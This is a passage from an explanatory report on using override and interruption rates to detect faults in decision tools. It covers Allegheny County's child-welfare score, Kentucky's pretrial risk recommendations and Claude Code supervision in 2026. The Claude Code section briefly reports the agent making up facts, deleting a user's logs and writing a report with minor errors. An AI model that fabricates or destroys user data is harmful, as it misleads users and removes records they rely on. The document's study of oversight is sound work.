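De-Arteaga and colleagues don't give f, the override rate for correct labels. It must be below 34%, because the overall rate of 34% is an average of f and the higher rate for wrong labels. They found that staff investigated 71% of all reports that should have had the label, whether or not it appeared, and that this share hardly varied with the displayed score. If the 71% also holds for the correctly labelled reports, f is about 29%.

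| Reports showing the "mandatory" label | Investigated | Overridden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 66% | 34% (r) |
| Label wrong | 57% | 43% (s) |
| Label correct (estimated) | 71% | 29% (f) |

The overall override rate of 34% could not have revealed this difference. The recalculated scores show which labels were wrong, so overrides can be counted separately for wrong and correct labels, which gives s and f directly. The formula r = e·s + (1 − e)·f then gives e, the share of labels that were wrong, as about 36%. This estimate is rough because e would be only 18% if staff had investigated 68% of correctly labelled reports instead of 71%.

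Staff were about one and a half times as likely to override a wrong label as a correct one, but they still accepted 57% of the wrong ones. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) cites the study as evidence that staff do not rely too heavily on the tool. The 57% acceptance rate makes the study weaker evidence for that than it may seem, although some of those acceptances were probably reasonable. A child whose corrected score is 16 is still at high risk, and the allegation itself may justify an investigation.

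Staff compensated more clearly when the displayed score was too low. Among reports displayed as 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those with understated scores and around 30% of the others. The county then accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose scores were understated, compared with 15% of the others. Since investigators never saw any score, this suggests that the recalculated scores were more accurate than the displayed ones.

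Overstated scores made much less difference than understated ones. Cheng and Chouldechova compared reports with the same displayed score and adjusted for the month, the supervisor and details such as the children's ages and the allegations. Staff were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate if the score was too low than if it was correct, and 4 points less likely if it was too high. Without the adjustments, the difference for scores that were too low was 27 points, so much of what the score had missed was probably visible in the report. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may find it easier to spot risk the score missed than risk it overstated, or may worry more about leaving a child in danger than about investigating unnecessarily.

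These results don't prove that anyone noticed an error, because a screener who ignored the score and read the records correctly would also make decisions that fit the recalculated score better than the displayed one. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that staff did use the tool, because the share of reports meriting the label that were investigated rose from 58% before launch to 71% after it. But after launch that share was about the same whether or not the label appeared, so it is unclear how the label could have caused the rise.

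Staff in Allegheny County also had advantages that many reviewers lack. They had heard the allegations, they could look up the correct records in another system, and a typical report took 30 to 60 minutes to process. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought experience of working without the tool might have helped too, but Cheng and Chouldechova detected no difference between screeners hired before the launch and those hired after it in how well they compensated for wrong scores.

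The fault could also change scores only for families with a history, because a query that wrongly returns zero makes no difference for a family without one. Families with wrong scores therefore differed from the rest in ways that could themselves have affected the decision. The estimates of s and f describe one agency's staff and one kind of error.

### Would a chart have caught the fault?

A chart of the override rate would probably not have shown the scoring fault, because the fault seems to have been present from the launch. The baseline would have included the wrong labels, so a rate of 34% would have looked normal. The rate might have shifted when the county repaired the fault in February 2019, but the cause would have been hard to identify because the county had also replaced the model in November 2018 and updated it in January 2019.

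Suppose instead that the tool had worked correctly for its first year, with an override rate of 29%, and the fault had then raised the rate to 34%. Cheng and Chouldechova's data contain 1,494 labelled reports over 20 months, or about 75 a month. A monthly p-chart would have limits of about 13% and 45% and would take about three years on average to signal the rise, longer than the real fault lasted. A CUSUM designed for this rise, with a threshold of 4, would take about seven months on average and give a false alarm about once in 11 years. Those figures assume that the baseline rate is known exactly, but an estimate from one year's 900 labels would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, almost a third of the rise.

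A fault that affects fewer cases is much harder to detect. If all labels were correct before the fault, the override rate rises by e × (s − f). With s at 43% and f at 29%, a fault that made every label wrong would raise the rate by 14 percentage points, and one that made a tenth of them wrong would raise it by 1.4. The next table uses these values of s and f, with hypothetical values of e, to show how many labels the county would need before the rise equalled three standard errors.

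| Share of labels that become wrong | Override rate | Labels needed | Time at 75 labels a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 43.0% | 95 | 5 to 6 weeks |
| 36% | 34.0% | 730 | 10 months |
| 20% | 31.8% | 2,400 | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 30.4% | 9,500 | 10.5 years |
| 5% | 29.7% | 38,000 | 42 years |

Halving the share of affected cases halves the rise but quadruples the amount of data needed.

Understated scores would not have appeared in the override rate. If a report should have had the label but didn't, the supervisor had nothing to override, and the report was left out of both the numerator and the denominator. A fall in the number of labels might have revealed this, as it did for the silent alert rules in Oregon, but only if the fault had begun after a normal period. The overall share of reports that staff investigated would not have revealed the fault either. It stayed at around 45%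 before and after the launch, probably because the agency investigates as many cases as its resources allow, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues.

Other events could have obscured the fault. In late 2017, staff shortages and a rise in calls led screeners to sort reports into piles by apparent seriousness before running the tool. Some of the reports they thought least serious turned out, a week or two later, to have high scores. If the override rate had risen that winter, the department could reasonably have blamed the backlog and not investigated further. The department was not monitoring that process at the time and says it was lucky to discover the problem.

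Recalculating a small sample of scores would have been much quicker. If a tenth of scores are wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one wrong score. Analysts would still have to tell faults from ordinary changes to the records, but could do so by inspecting individual inputs. By 2019, the department was developing software to track the tool's inputs and warn staff of significant changes.

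### How well reviewers notice wrong outputs elsewhere

Reviewers in other settings often accept wrong outputs, though the evidence varies with who they are and what task they are doing. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias, or over-reliance on automated outputs, and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work, and the few studies that did find bias in experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker effects. Allegheny's results fit this pattern of less automation bias among experts doing realistic work.

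However, the mammography experiment with radiologists showed that expertise is not a reliable safeguard. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study of pathologists who estimated how much of a sample was tumour. When the AI's recommendation matched a pathologist's own mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake. An override log would record such a case as agreement.

Some reviewers are more likely to reject correct advice from an AI system than to follow incorrect advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found this in an experiment with both West Point cadets and members of the public. In the terms used for Allegheny, their f was high. Reviewers may also respond differently depending on the direction of the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow mistakenly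 lenient recommendations and discount mistakenly harsh ones.

Workload may also affect s, but it's unclear in which direction. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which time pressure made people rely on automation more and another in which they relied on it less. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. An organisation therefore can't assume that its reviewers would match Allegheny's 43%. If they overrode only 33% of wrong outputs and still 29% of correct ones, the gap between s and f would shrink from 14 points to 4, and a chart would need about twelve times as many cases to detect the same fault.

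## Kentucky's pretrial risk scores: override rates after a change in the law

The fault in Allegheny's tool probably dated from its launch, and the county took two and a half years to find it. In Kentucky, House Bill 463 (HB 463) changed how judges were supposed to use a risk score when they set bail, and it took effect on a published date, 8 June 2011. Anyone charting the judges' decisions would have seen a sudden jump and known the likely reason. It is harder to tell how much of the jump the law caused and how to interpret the slow reversal that followed.

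### The score and the recommendation

After an arrest, a judge decides on what terms the defendant can leave jail before trial. The judge can require a payment, called money bail, or release the defendant without one. Kentucky's judges usually decide in a few minutes over the phone, after an officer of the state's pretrial agency describes the case.

The risk score was meant to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. Officers could add it up by hand from a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, which Albright (2025) reproduces in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. The total could range from 0 to 24 points. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and an earlier felony conviction added 1. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges heard the risk level but not the number of points.

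Before HB 463, officers could leave the risk level out of the call. The law required them to include it and recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

An override here is a judge's decision to require money bail, or to refuse release, for a low- or moderate-risk defendant. The exposure is the number of low- and moderate-risk cases. Before June 2011, the same decision was not an override because there was no recommendation to reject. A series that covers the periods before and after the law took effect therefore has to track the rate of harsh bail decisions (money bail or detention), which is an override rate only from June 2011 onward.

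About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have covered scores below 4 instead of below 14. Many overrides therefore reflected disagreement between judges and legislators about how much risk to accept, so they are weak evidence about the score's accuracy.

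### The jump in 2011 and its fade

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, was the first to study the law's effects, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). According to The Intercept (2020), she found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, and by more among low- and moderate-risk defendants. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared, which Stevenson attributed to judges returning to their "prior ways".

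Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013 (the main regression table lists 142,466). The share of low- and moderate-risk cases released without money bail rose from 31% by about 15 percentage points. These cases make up 90% of the total, so the rise equals 13 or 14 points across all cases, close to Stevenson's figure.

Albright counts judges' decisions, while Stevenson's figure counts releases. A defendant given money bail may pay it and go home, so bail decisions can change a great deal while the jail population hardly changes. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Kentucky reform ultimately did not increase the total number of releases.

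Subtracting Albright's estimated effects from the earlier rates of harsh bail gives approximate override rates after the law:

| Cases | Harsh bail before the law | Override rate after the law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of 0 | 40% | 25% |
| Score of 13 | 82% | 72% |
| All low and moderate risk | 69% | 54% |

Even when the law was new, then, judges overrode more than half of its recommendations.

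### Known and unknown dates

The date of HB 463 is known, so an analyst can test for its effect once, by comparing the months before June 2011 with the months after. The later fade has no known starting date, and a fault in the score wouldn't have one either. Detecting those changes requires a control chart or a CUSUM, which checks for a change repeatedly.

Detecting a change takes more data when its date is unknown. With a 5% chance of a false positive, a test at one known date needs a difference of about two standard errors. If the analyst searches the middle 70% of a long series for the most likely date, the difference has to be nearly three standard errors, which takes more than twice as much data for a change of the same size. An analyst who spots a step on a plot and then tests it as if the date had been known in advance will find too many changes. The bend in the Seoul hospital's override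 rate came from this kind of search, but the date of HB 463 is known from the statute.

The usual method for a known date is an interrupted time series. Let Y be the percentage of low- and moderate-risk cases with harsh bail in month t, and let T be the first month under the law. D is 0 before T and 1 from T onwards. The regression is

Y = β0 + β1·t + β2·D + β3·D·(t − T) + error

- β0 is the level at the start of the series.
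- β1 is the monthly trend before the law, which the model assumes would have continued without it.
- β2 is the immediate change in level when the law takes effect.
- β3 is the change in the monthly trend afterwards.

After k months, the estimated effect of the law is β2 + β3·k. Suppose harsh bail was steady at 69% before the law, fell by 15 points when it took effect, and then rose by 0.14 points a month. Then β0 is 69, β1 is 0, β2 is −15 and β3 is +0.14. The effect is −15 points at first and about −7.5 after 54 months, roughly the pace of the fade that Stevenson found. Without β3, the model would show only the average effect over the whole period, not the fade. If most of the fade comes early, a straight line also fits poorly, and the model would need a curve or separate estimates for each year.

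To estimate the law's effect, the analyst has to extend the earlier trend past the date of the law, which requires a long baseline. Suppose each monthly percentage has a standard error of one point. With three months of data before the law, the standard error of the slope β1 is 0.7 points a month, which grows to 17 points when the line is extended for two years. With 24 months of data, the error after two years is 0.7 points. Neighbouring months also tend to have similar percentages, so ordinary regression formulas make these estimates look more precise than they are.

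Kentucky had a long record of bail decisions, but its risk score changed on 18 March 2011, less than three months before the law took effect. The agency dropped one question, changed the points for seven others and raised the threshold for high risk from 13 to 14. A defendant with a pending case, a missed court date, earlier misdemeanour and felony convictions, and a current term of felony probation scores 13 points under both versions, which is high risk under the old one but moderate under the new one. Albright therefore discarded all decisions before 18 March. This kept the meaning of the risk levels constant but left only 82 days of baseline, too few to estimate a trend.

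### Comparing cases the law did not cover

A comparison group can stand in for the missing trend. HB 463 recommended nothing for high-risk defendants, so Albright used them to estimate what would have happened without a recommendation. This method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group:

effect = (after − before, low and moderate risk) − (after − before, high risk)

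If judges had become more lenient with everyone in June 2011, the subtraction would have removed that change. But decisions about high-risk defendants hardly changed, and adding controls for the charge, the judge and the county made little difference to the result. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the law. Albright found no sign of diverging trends before the law, but the 82 days of data from that period allow only a weak check of this assumption.

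Besides changing bail, HB 463 required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. People accused of those offences would no longer reach a bail judge, so the remaining cases could be more serious on average. That could change the override rate even if judges made decisions the same way as before. Albright used a Louisville police document to identify the affected charges and removed them from both periods. This handles the main change in who was arrested, but officers kept some discretion over arrests, and how they used it could also have changed.

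The law also required officers to mention the risk level in bail calls and attached a recommendation to it. To separate the effects of these changes, Albright compared defendants on either side of the high-risk threshold. After the law, release without money bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the threshold than just above it. But a gap of 6.5 points had existed before the law, because judges already heard the words "moderate" and "high" in many cases and because defendants above the threshold more often had felony convictions. The 6.2-point increase in the gap is the estimated effect of the recommendation on borderline cases.

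That estimate is too high if some judges did not hear the risk level before the law. The boundary between low and moderate risk provides a check, because the label changes there but the recommendation doesn't. The gap at that boundary was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests judges had used the risk level in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9). After adjusting for the other 20%, the effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points, a 30–40% increase over the 16% of defendants with a score of 14 who were released without money bail. The 80% figure is uncertain because the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

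A simpler test supports the same conclusion. People arrested for a misdemeanour with a score of 0 are obviously low risk, so the label gives the judge no new information. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Albright suggests that judges feel safer being lenient when they can point to a recommendation if something goes wrong. The data fit this explanation but do not measure what judges feared. This matters for monitoring overrides because adding a recommendation to a score can change decisions even when the score stays the same.

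*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, by Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, uses another design for a change with a known date. It effectively compares defendants booked just before and just after the adoption of a risk score, because people booked a few days apart are likely to be similar. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers found that release without payment was more common after the change. A comparison so close to the date can't show whether the effect lasts.

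### Judges who responded differently

An average fall of 15 points could mean every judge became somewhat more lenient, or that half the judges changed a lot and half ignored the law. An earlier version of Albright's study (Albright, 2023) found that judges differed in how closely they followed the recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, stress that the effects of risk scores depend on how judges use them.

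Because of this variation, the statewide rate can change when the mix of judges changes. Suppose half of cases go to judges who now override 39% of recommendations and half to judges who still override 69%. The overall rate is 54%. If retirements or a new rota give the second group 60% of cases, the rate rises to 57%, even though no judge's own override rate has changed. An analyst can check for this by giving each judge a separate β2 in the regression, or by charting the judges in groups by how they first responded to the law.

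Variation between judges can also widen racial gaps. In the earlier version of the study, Albright found that the recommendations increased the gap between Black and white defendants in release without money bail, even at identical risk scores, and attributed this to differences between judges. The 2025 version focuses on the average effect and omits the racial result.

The racial gap among defendants with the same score can widen because judges override the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which is how the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the Kentucky findings. It can also widen when no judge treats defendants differently by race, if judges with different mixes of defendants respond differently to the law. Suppose two judges each decide 1,000 moderate-risk cases and used to grant release without money bail in 30% of them. After the law, the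 first, whose defendants are 90% white, raises this to 50%, and the second, whose defendants are half Black and half white, raises it to only 35%. If each judge applies the same rate to both races, 44.6% of white defendants and 37.5% of Black defendants across both courts now get release without money bail. This seven-point gap disappears when Black and white defendants are compared within each judge's cases. The two causes have different remedies, so a court that finds such a gap needs the breakdown by judge before it acts.

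### A new baseline after the law

A chart with limits from before June 2011 would have been useless afterwards. Albright's sample contains roughly 4,300 low- and moderate-risk cases a month, so a p-chart centred on 69% would have limits of about 67% and 71%. Every month after the law would fall far below the lower limit. If the rate of harsh bail then rose from 54% to 61% over four and a half years, every point would still be below that limit, and the chart would keep signalling the effect of the law.

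With a new baseline of 54%, the limits are about 52% and 56%. A rise of 0.14 points a month would bring the average monthly rate to the upper limit after about 16 months. Real month-to-month drift would require wider limits, which the rate would take longer to reach.

The new baseline also has to be finished before the next change. Collecting 25 monthly points from June 2011 would have taken until July 2013, when Kentucky replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment, a score developed by a private foundation. That changed the meaning of "moderate risk", so the state would have needed another baseline. With weekly points of about 1,000 cases each, the first baseline would have been ready before the end of 2011 and would have contained less of the fade. If a long baseline is collected during a slow rise, the centre line is too high and part of the rise looks normal.

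Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems*, studied a later Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without a judge's decision. It cut total hours in detention by 43% and raised missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points. The automatic releases no longer count among the recommendations judges can override, and they are likely to be the cases in which judges most often followed the recommendation. Suppose these cases were 30% of the total, and judges overrode 40% of recommendations in them and 60% in the rest. Removing them would raise the override rate from 54% to 60%, even though more defendants would be released without paying bail.

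### Old habits or a worse score?

Someone who began monitoring in the summer of 2011 would have seen a fairly low override rate that then rose for years. A score that was losing accuracy could produce the same pattern, but other evidence can help distinguish the two explanations.

If judges are returning to their old habits, the rate of harsh bail should drift back towards its level before the law, about 69%, and then stop. If the score is failing, there is no reason to expect the rate to stop there. The older data could help distinguish these explanations, which is a good reason to keep the old series even after the chart has a new baseline.

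If judges become stricter in general, their decisions about high-risk defendants should also become harsher, although judges already set harsh bail in more than 80% of those cases, which leaves little room for an increase. Albright cites research in which judges made harsher decisions after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. An event like that would raise the override rate without any change in the score or in the judges' opinion of it.

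The most direct check is to compare scores with outcomes, to see whether the score still predicts missed court dates and new arrests. Recalculating old scores would reveal clerical or software errors but not a loss of accuracy as the population changes, because a fixed checklist gives the same points for the same answers. DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2020), in *Public safety assessment*, ran this kind of test on Kentucky's replacement score and also examined whether its predictions differed by race.

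Such a test can only measure outcomes for released defendants, because only they can miss court or be rearrested. If judges return to demanding money from the moderate-risk defendants who worry them most, the moderate-risk defendants who go free will be safer as a group than before. They would then appear to do better than the score predicts, and the change in judges' decisions would make the score seem less accurate. Comparing outcomes for defendants seen by lenient and strict judges would help show how much of the difference comes from the judges' choices.

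## Claude Code in early 2026: user interruptions and overlapping product changes

Users of Claude Code went through at least three changes in seven weeks, each smaller than the single change that Kentucky's judges faced on a date everyone knew. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude Code, gave the full list only afterwards. Claude Code is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out programming tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands. Each of these actions is a tool call. Users can stop the agent at any moment, and the software logs each interruption.

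Anthropic has not published a chart of overrides for this period, so this section can only illustrate what one might have shown. The calculations combine published figures with assumed ones.

### Permission requests, interruptions and undone edits

A user can override a coding agent by refusing a permission request, interrupting a run or undoing an edit. For refusals, the exposure is the number of requests the user sees. For interruptions, it can be the number of tool calls or of turns. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. For undone edits, the exposure is the number of edits, but the overrides are hard to count because programmers can undo a change in their own editor, which leaves nothing in the agent's log.

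Claude Code's set of permission requests keeps changing. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for Claude Code shows that updates on 7 and 10 March added commands that run without asking, and that another on 16 April exempted more read-only commands. Suppose users refuse 4 of every 100 requests, and an update removes the requests for 20 harmless commands that everyone approved. The refusal rate rises to 5% (4 of 80), although users still refuse the same actions.

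Interruptions have many causes besides bad output. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a Claude model to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of cases, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step alone, and in 5%, the user had changed the requirements.

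A single product change can make one of these reasons more common and another less common. If users interrupt 7% of turns, for reasons in those proportions, slowness accounts for about 1.2 percentage points and corrections for about 2.2. A change that made the agent faster but less careful might halve the interruptions for slowness and raise those for corrections by a quarter, leaving the total at about 7%.

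The number of interruptions counted depends on how the log marks them. A session log that Mario Zechner published uses one marker for a request that the user interrupted and another for a request interrupted "for tool use". A script that searches for the exact text of the first marker will miss the second.

### How experience changes supervision

Anthropic's study covers interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Its comparisons by user experience include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

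Anthropic explains the combination as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop the agent halfway. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The difference is only four percentage points, but it nearly doubles the rate, which is a large change for a control chart.

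The study doesn't establish that experience alone causes the difference. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the default settings steer new users towards approving each action. Users who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who didn't give up earlier, and they may have supervised differently from the start.

The overall interruption rate depends on the mix of new and experienced users. Anthropic reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. The next table uses the study's interruption rates of 5% for new users and 9% for experienced users. Its other figures are assumptions.

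| Situation | New users' share of turns | Rate among new users | Rate among experienced users | Overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 50% | 5% | 9% | 7.0% |
| Turns double, all the extra from new users | 75% | 5% | 9% | 6.0% |
| The same growth, plus a fault that adds a point for everyone | 75% | 6% | 10% | 7.0% |
| Later, when most of the newcomers have gained experience | 25% | 5% | 9% | 8.0% |

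With 100,000 turns a week, a p-chart centred on 7% has limits of about 6.8% and 7.2%. It would signal a change in the second and fourth rows, where the model is unchanged, but not in the third, where the model has got worse. A burst of new sign-ups first lowers the rate and then raises it for months as the new users learn, which looks much like a slow deterioration in the model.

Auto-approval changes the refusal rate in a similar way. If the users who switch it on seldom refused anything, their requests drop out of the exposure and the refusal rate among the remaining requests rises.

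### Charts for counts per unit of exposure

A p-chart treats every unit as either overridden or not. That works for turns, but a session can contain several interruptions. The chart for such counts is the u-chart, which plots events per unit of exposure. If the baseline has C events in N units, the centre line is u = C/N, and the limits for a later period with n units are

u ± 3√(u/n)

The formula assumes that events occur independently at a constant average rate, so their counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The c-chart that the Oregon researchers used for drug alerts is the special case with constant exposure.

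Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. If a team ran 100 sessions a week, a u-chart centred on 5.4 would have limits of about 4.7 and 6.1, so a weekly average of 3.3 would clearly signal a change. The agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so the drop in interventions probably reflected an improvement.

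Interruptions are probably not independent, because one badly misunderstood task can produce a dozen in an afternoon. Limits used in practice therefore have to allow for overdispersion, as those on the hospital charts do.

### One programmer's logs

Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip maker AMD, filed a public complaint on Anthropic's GitHub bug tracker on 2 April 2026, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* describes her evidence as an analysis of more than 6,800 sessions and nearly 235,000 tool calls.

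Her collaborator Ben Vanik posted a report with the same data, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). It covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April. Claude wrote the report from the logs, and it contains minor errors, such as labeling one week's figure the lowest when a later week's is lower. The logs appear to record one person's work, mostly low-level systems programming.

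The report gives the number of user interruptions per 1,000 tool calls in four periods. It doesn't give the number of tool calls in each period, but we can estimate it from other figures. In the first period, 72 edits were to files that the agent had not recently read. These were 6.2% of all edits, and edits were 7.1% of tool calls, so there were about 16,000 tool calls. The same calculation gives estimates for the next two periods, and subtracting all three estimates from the total gives the fourth.

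| Period | Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | Estimated tool calls | Estimated interruptions | Interruptions per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 January to 12 February | 0.9 | 16,000 | 15 | 1 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 1.9 | 109,000 | 210 | 9 |
| 8 to 23 March | 5.9 | 97,000 | 570 | 36 |
| 24 March to 1 April | 11.4 | 13,000 | 145 | 16 |

The rates in the first two periods, 0.9 and 1.9, differ by 2.8 standard errors, just short of the usual three, even if every interruption was independent. This allows for the uncertainty in the first rate, which is based on only 15 interruptions. A u-chart centred on 0.9 would ignore that uncertainty and put the limits for the second period at about 0.6 and 1.2, so 1.9 would count as a signal. The rise in March is far too large to be Poisson noise.

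The size of the rise depends on whether interruptions are counted per prompt or per tool call. Between 1 February and 8 March, the user typed 7,348 prompts and interrupted about 3 times per 100 prompts. Afterwards, the user typed 3,975 prompts and interrupted about 18 times per 100. Interruptions per prompt therefore rose sixfold, while interruptions per tool call rose less than fourfold. The per-prompt rate rose more because each prompt led to about 28 tool calls, up from 17. Longer runs give the user more chances to interrupt after each prompt, so the per-prompt rate rises even if every action is as good as before.

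The last two rows of the table show a bigger conflict. Interruptions per tool call nearly doubled in late March, but interruptions per day fell by more than half because the user was running far less work. He had also gone from one to three sessions at a time in February, to between five and ten or more across ten projects in early March, to single sessions under close supervision after 8 March. One person can watch a single session more carefully than ten, so the return to close supervision would raise interruptions per tool call even if the model hadn't changed. Part of the late March rise may therefore come from the change in supervision.

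Software updates may also have affected the count. On 10 March, Anthropic fixed a bug that could leave the Escape key, which interrupts the agent, unresponsive after a user cancelled a request. An update the next day made it easier to go back and edit the interrupted prompt. Both came within three days of the date that divides the report's good and bad periods. They are unlikely to explain a threefold rise, but a chart of interruptions would need to show them.

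Missing records are another problem. Vanik says that Claude had deleted his January logs. According to the report, requests to Anthropic's servers rose 80-fold, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, while the number of prompts hardly changed. The report attributes the rise partly to the extra parallel sessions and partly to wasted work. But the February figure is hard to believe, because the first period alone had about 16,000 tool calls, more than ten for every request recorded in the whole month. Most of February's requests are probably missing, so a rate that used the recorded number as its denominator would be meaningless.

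### What caused the decline?

The report blames a reduction in "thinking", the reasoning the model writes before it acts. It estimates that the median length fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 by the end of the month. It notes that Claude Code began to hide the reasoning from users in early March. Meanwhile, the agent read less before editing files, going from 6.6 reads per edit in the first period to 2.0 in the third.

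Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. He named two other changes. Adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason, arrived with the launch of Opus 4.6 on 9 February. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort. In a follow-up comment that VibeCodeHQ quotes, Laurenzo said that no effort setting her team had tested removed the problem.

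A change to the display alone can alter the interruption rate. A user who replied to Cherny wrote that he stopped Claude when he saw its reasoning going in the wrong direction. If the software hides the reasoning, such users can no longer interrupt for that reason. In the terms used earlier, s falls while the model's error rate stays the same.

The report's figures could have been used to test whether hiding the reasoning mattered. The share of reasoning that was hidden rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 25% on 7 March, 58% on 8 March and almost 100% by 10 March, so for a few days some reasoning was hidden and some was visible. If each session had only one or the other, comparing interruption rates between the two groups on the same day would have separated the effect of the display from that of other changes. The report instead compares dates, and highlights that a complaint about quality appeared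 on the day the share passed 50%, which is not a meaningful threshold for any single user.

The decline began before the first change that Anthropic later held responsible. Reads per edit had dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the default effort changed. The introduction of adaptive thinking fits that timing better. Cherny reviewed five transcripts from another user and found that every request had used high effort, yet the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts. But reads per edit had fallen from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 in the week of 2 February, before adaptive thinking was introduced. The baseline was therefore unstable from the start, and it also spans the launch of a new model. The evidence doesn't show whether the early decline came from the model, the settings or the kind of work.

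### Three changes in seven weeks

Anthropic's 23 April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributes the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

On 4 March (3 March according to Cherny's reply), Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning could make the program look frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

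On 26 March an update introduced a bug. Anthropic intended the update to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to save computing costs. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

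The first two changes overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, and none of the three was officially active from 10 to 16 April. Because each change affected different sessions on different dates, the combined effect looked like broad and inconsistent deterioration. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but says the reports were "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback at first".

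Internal use didn't reproduce the problems either. Many staff ran test builds instead of the public version. An internal experiment and a separate change to the display also made the bug harder to reproduce, and the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says that the symptoms in Laurenzo's report closely match the three causes, though the postmortem doesn't verify all her claims. The dates only partly support this. Her data end on 1 April, so they can't reflect the brevity instruction and include just one week of the bug. The lower effort setting was in place for most of March, but none of the three causes can explain symptoms in February.

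### Splitting the rate by who was affected

Each change left some users or sessions unaffected. Anthropic could have compared these with the affected ones over the same days, so that influences common to both, such as a holiday, would cancel out.

| Change | Affected | Possible comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower default effort, 4 March to 7 April | Users on the default setting | Users who had chosen a setting themselves |
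| Lost reasoning, 26 March to 10 April | Sessions resumed after more than an hour idle | Sessions with no such break |
| Brevity instruction, 16 to 20 April | Users with the new release | Users who had not yet updated |

Suppose resumed sessions account for 10% of turns and a bug raises their interruption rate from 7% to 12%. The overall rate rises only to 7.5%. With 100,000 turns a week, that increase is outside the limits of an ordinary p-chart. But if changes in the mix of users normally move the rate by half a point from week to week, the increase is no bigger than one standard deviation and nobody would notice it. A separate chart for resumed sessions would show the full five-point rise. Although that chart has only a tenth of the data, the rise is almost nine standard deviations, even with the same half-point variation, because the other sessions no longer dilute the effect.

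Users are not randomly assigned to the comparison groups. People who choose their own effort setting are probably more experienced, and those who update quickly may be keener users. The difference-in-differences method from the Kentucky study allows for such differences, but the groups may not follow parallel trends when new users are arriving quickly. In that case, it is worth splitting the groups by experience too.

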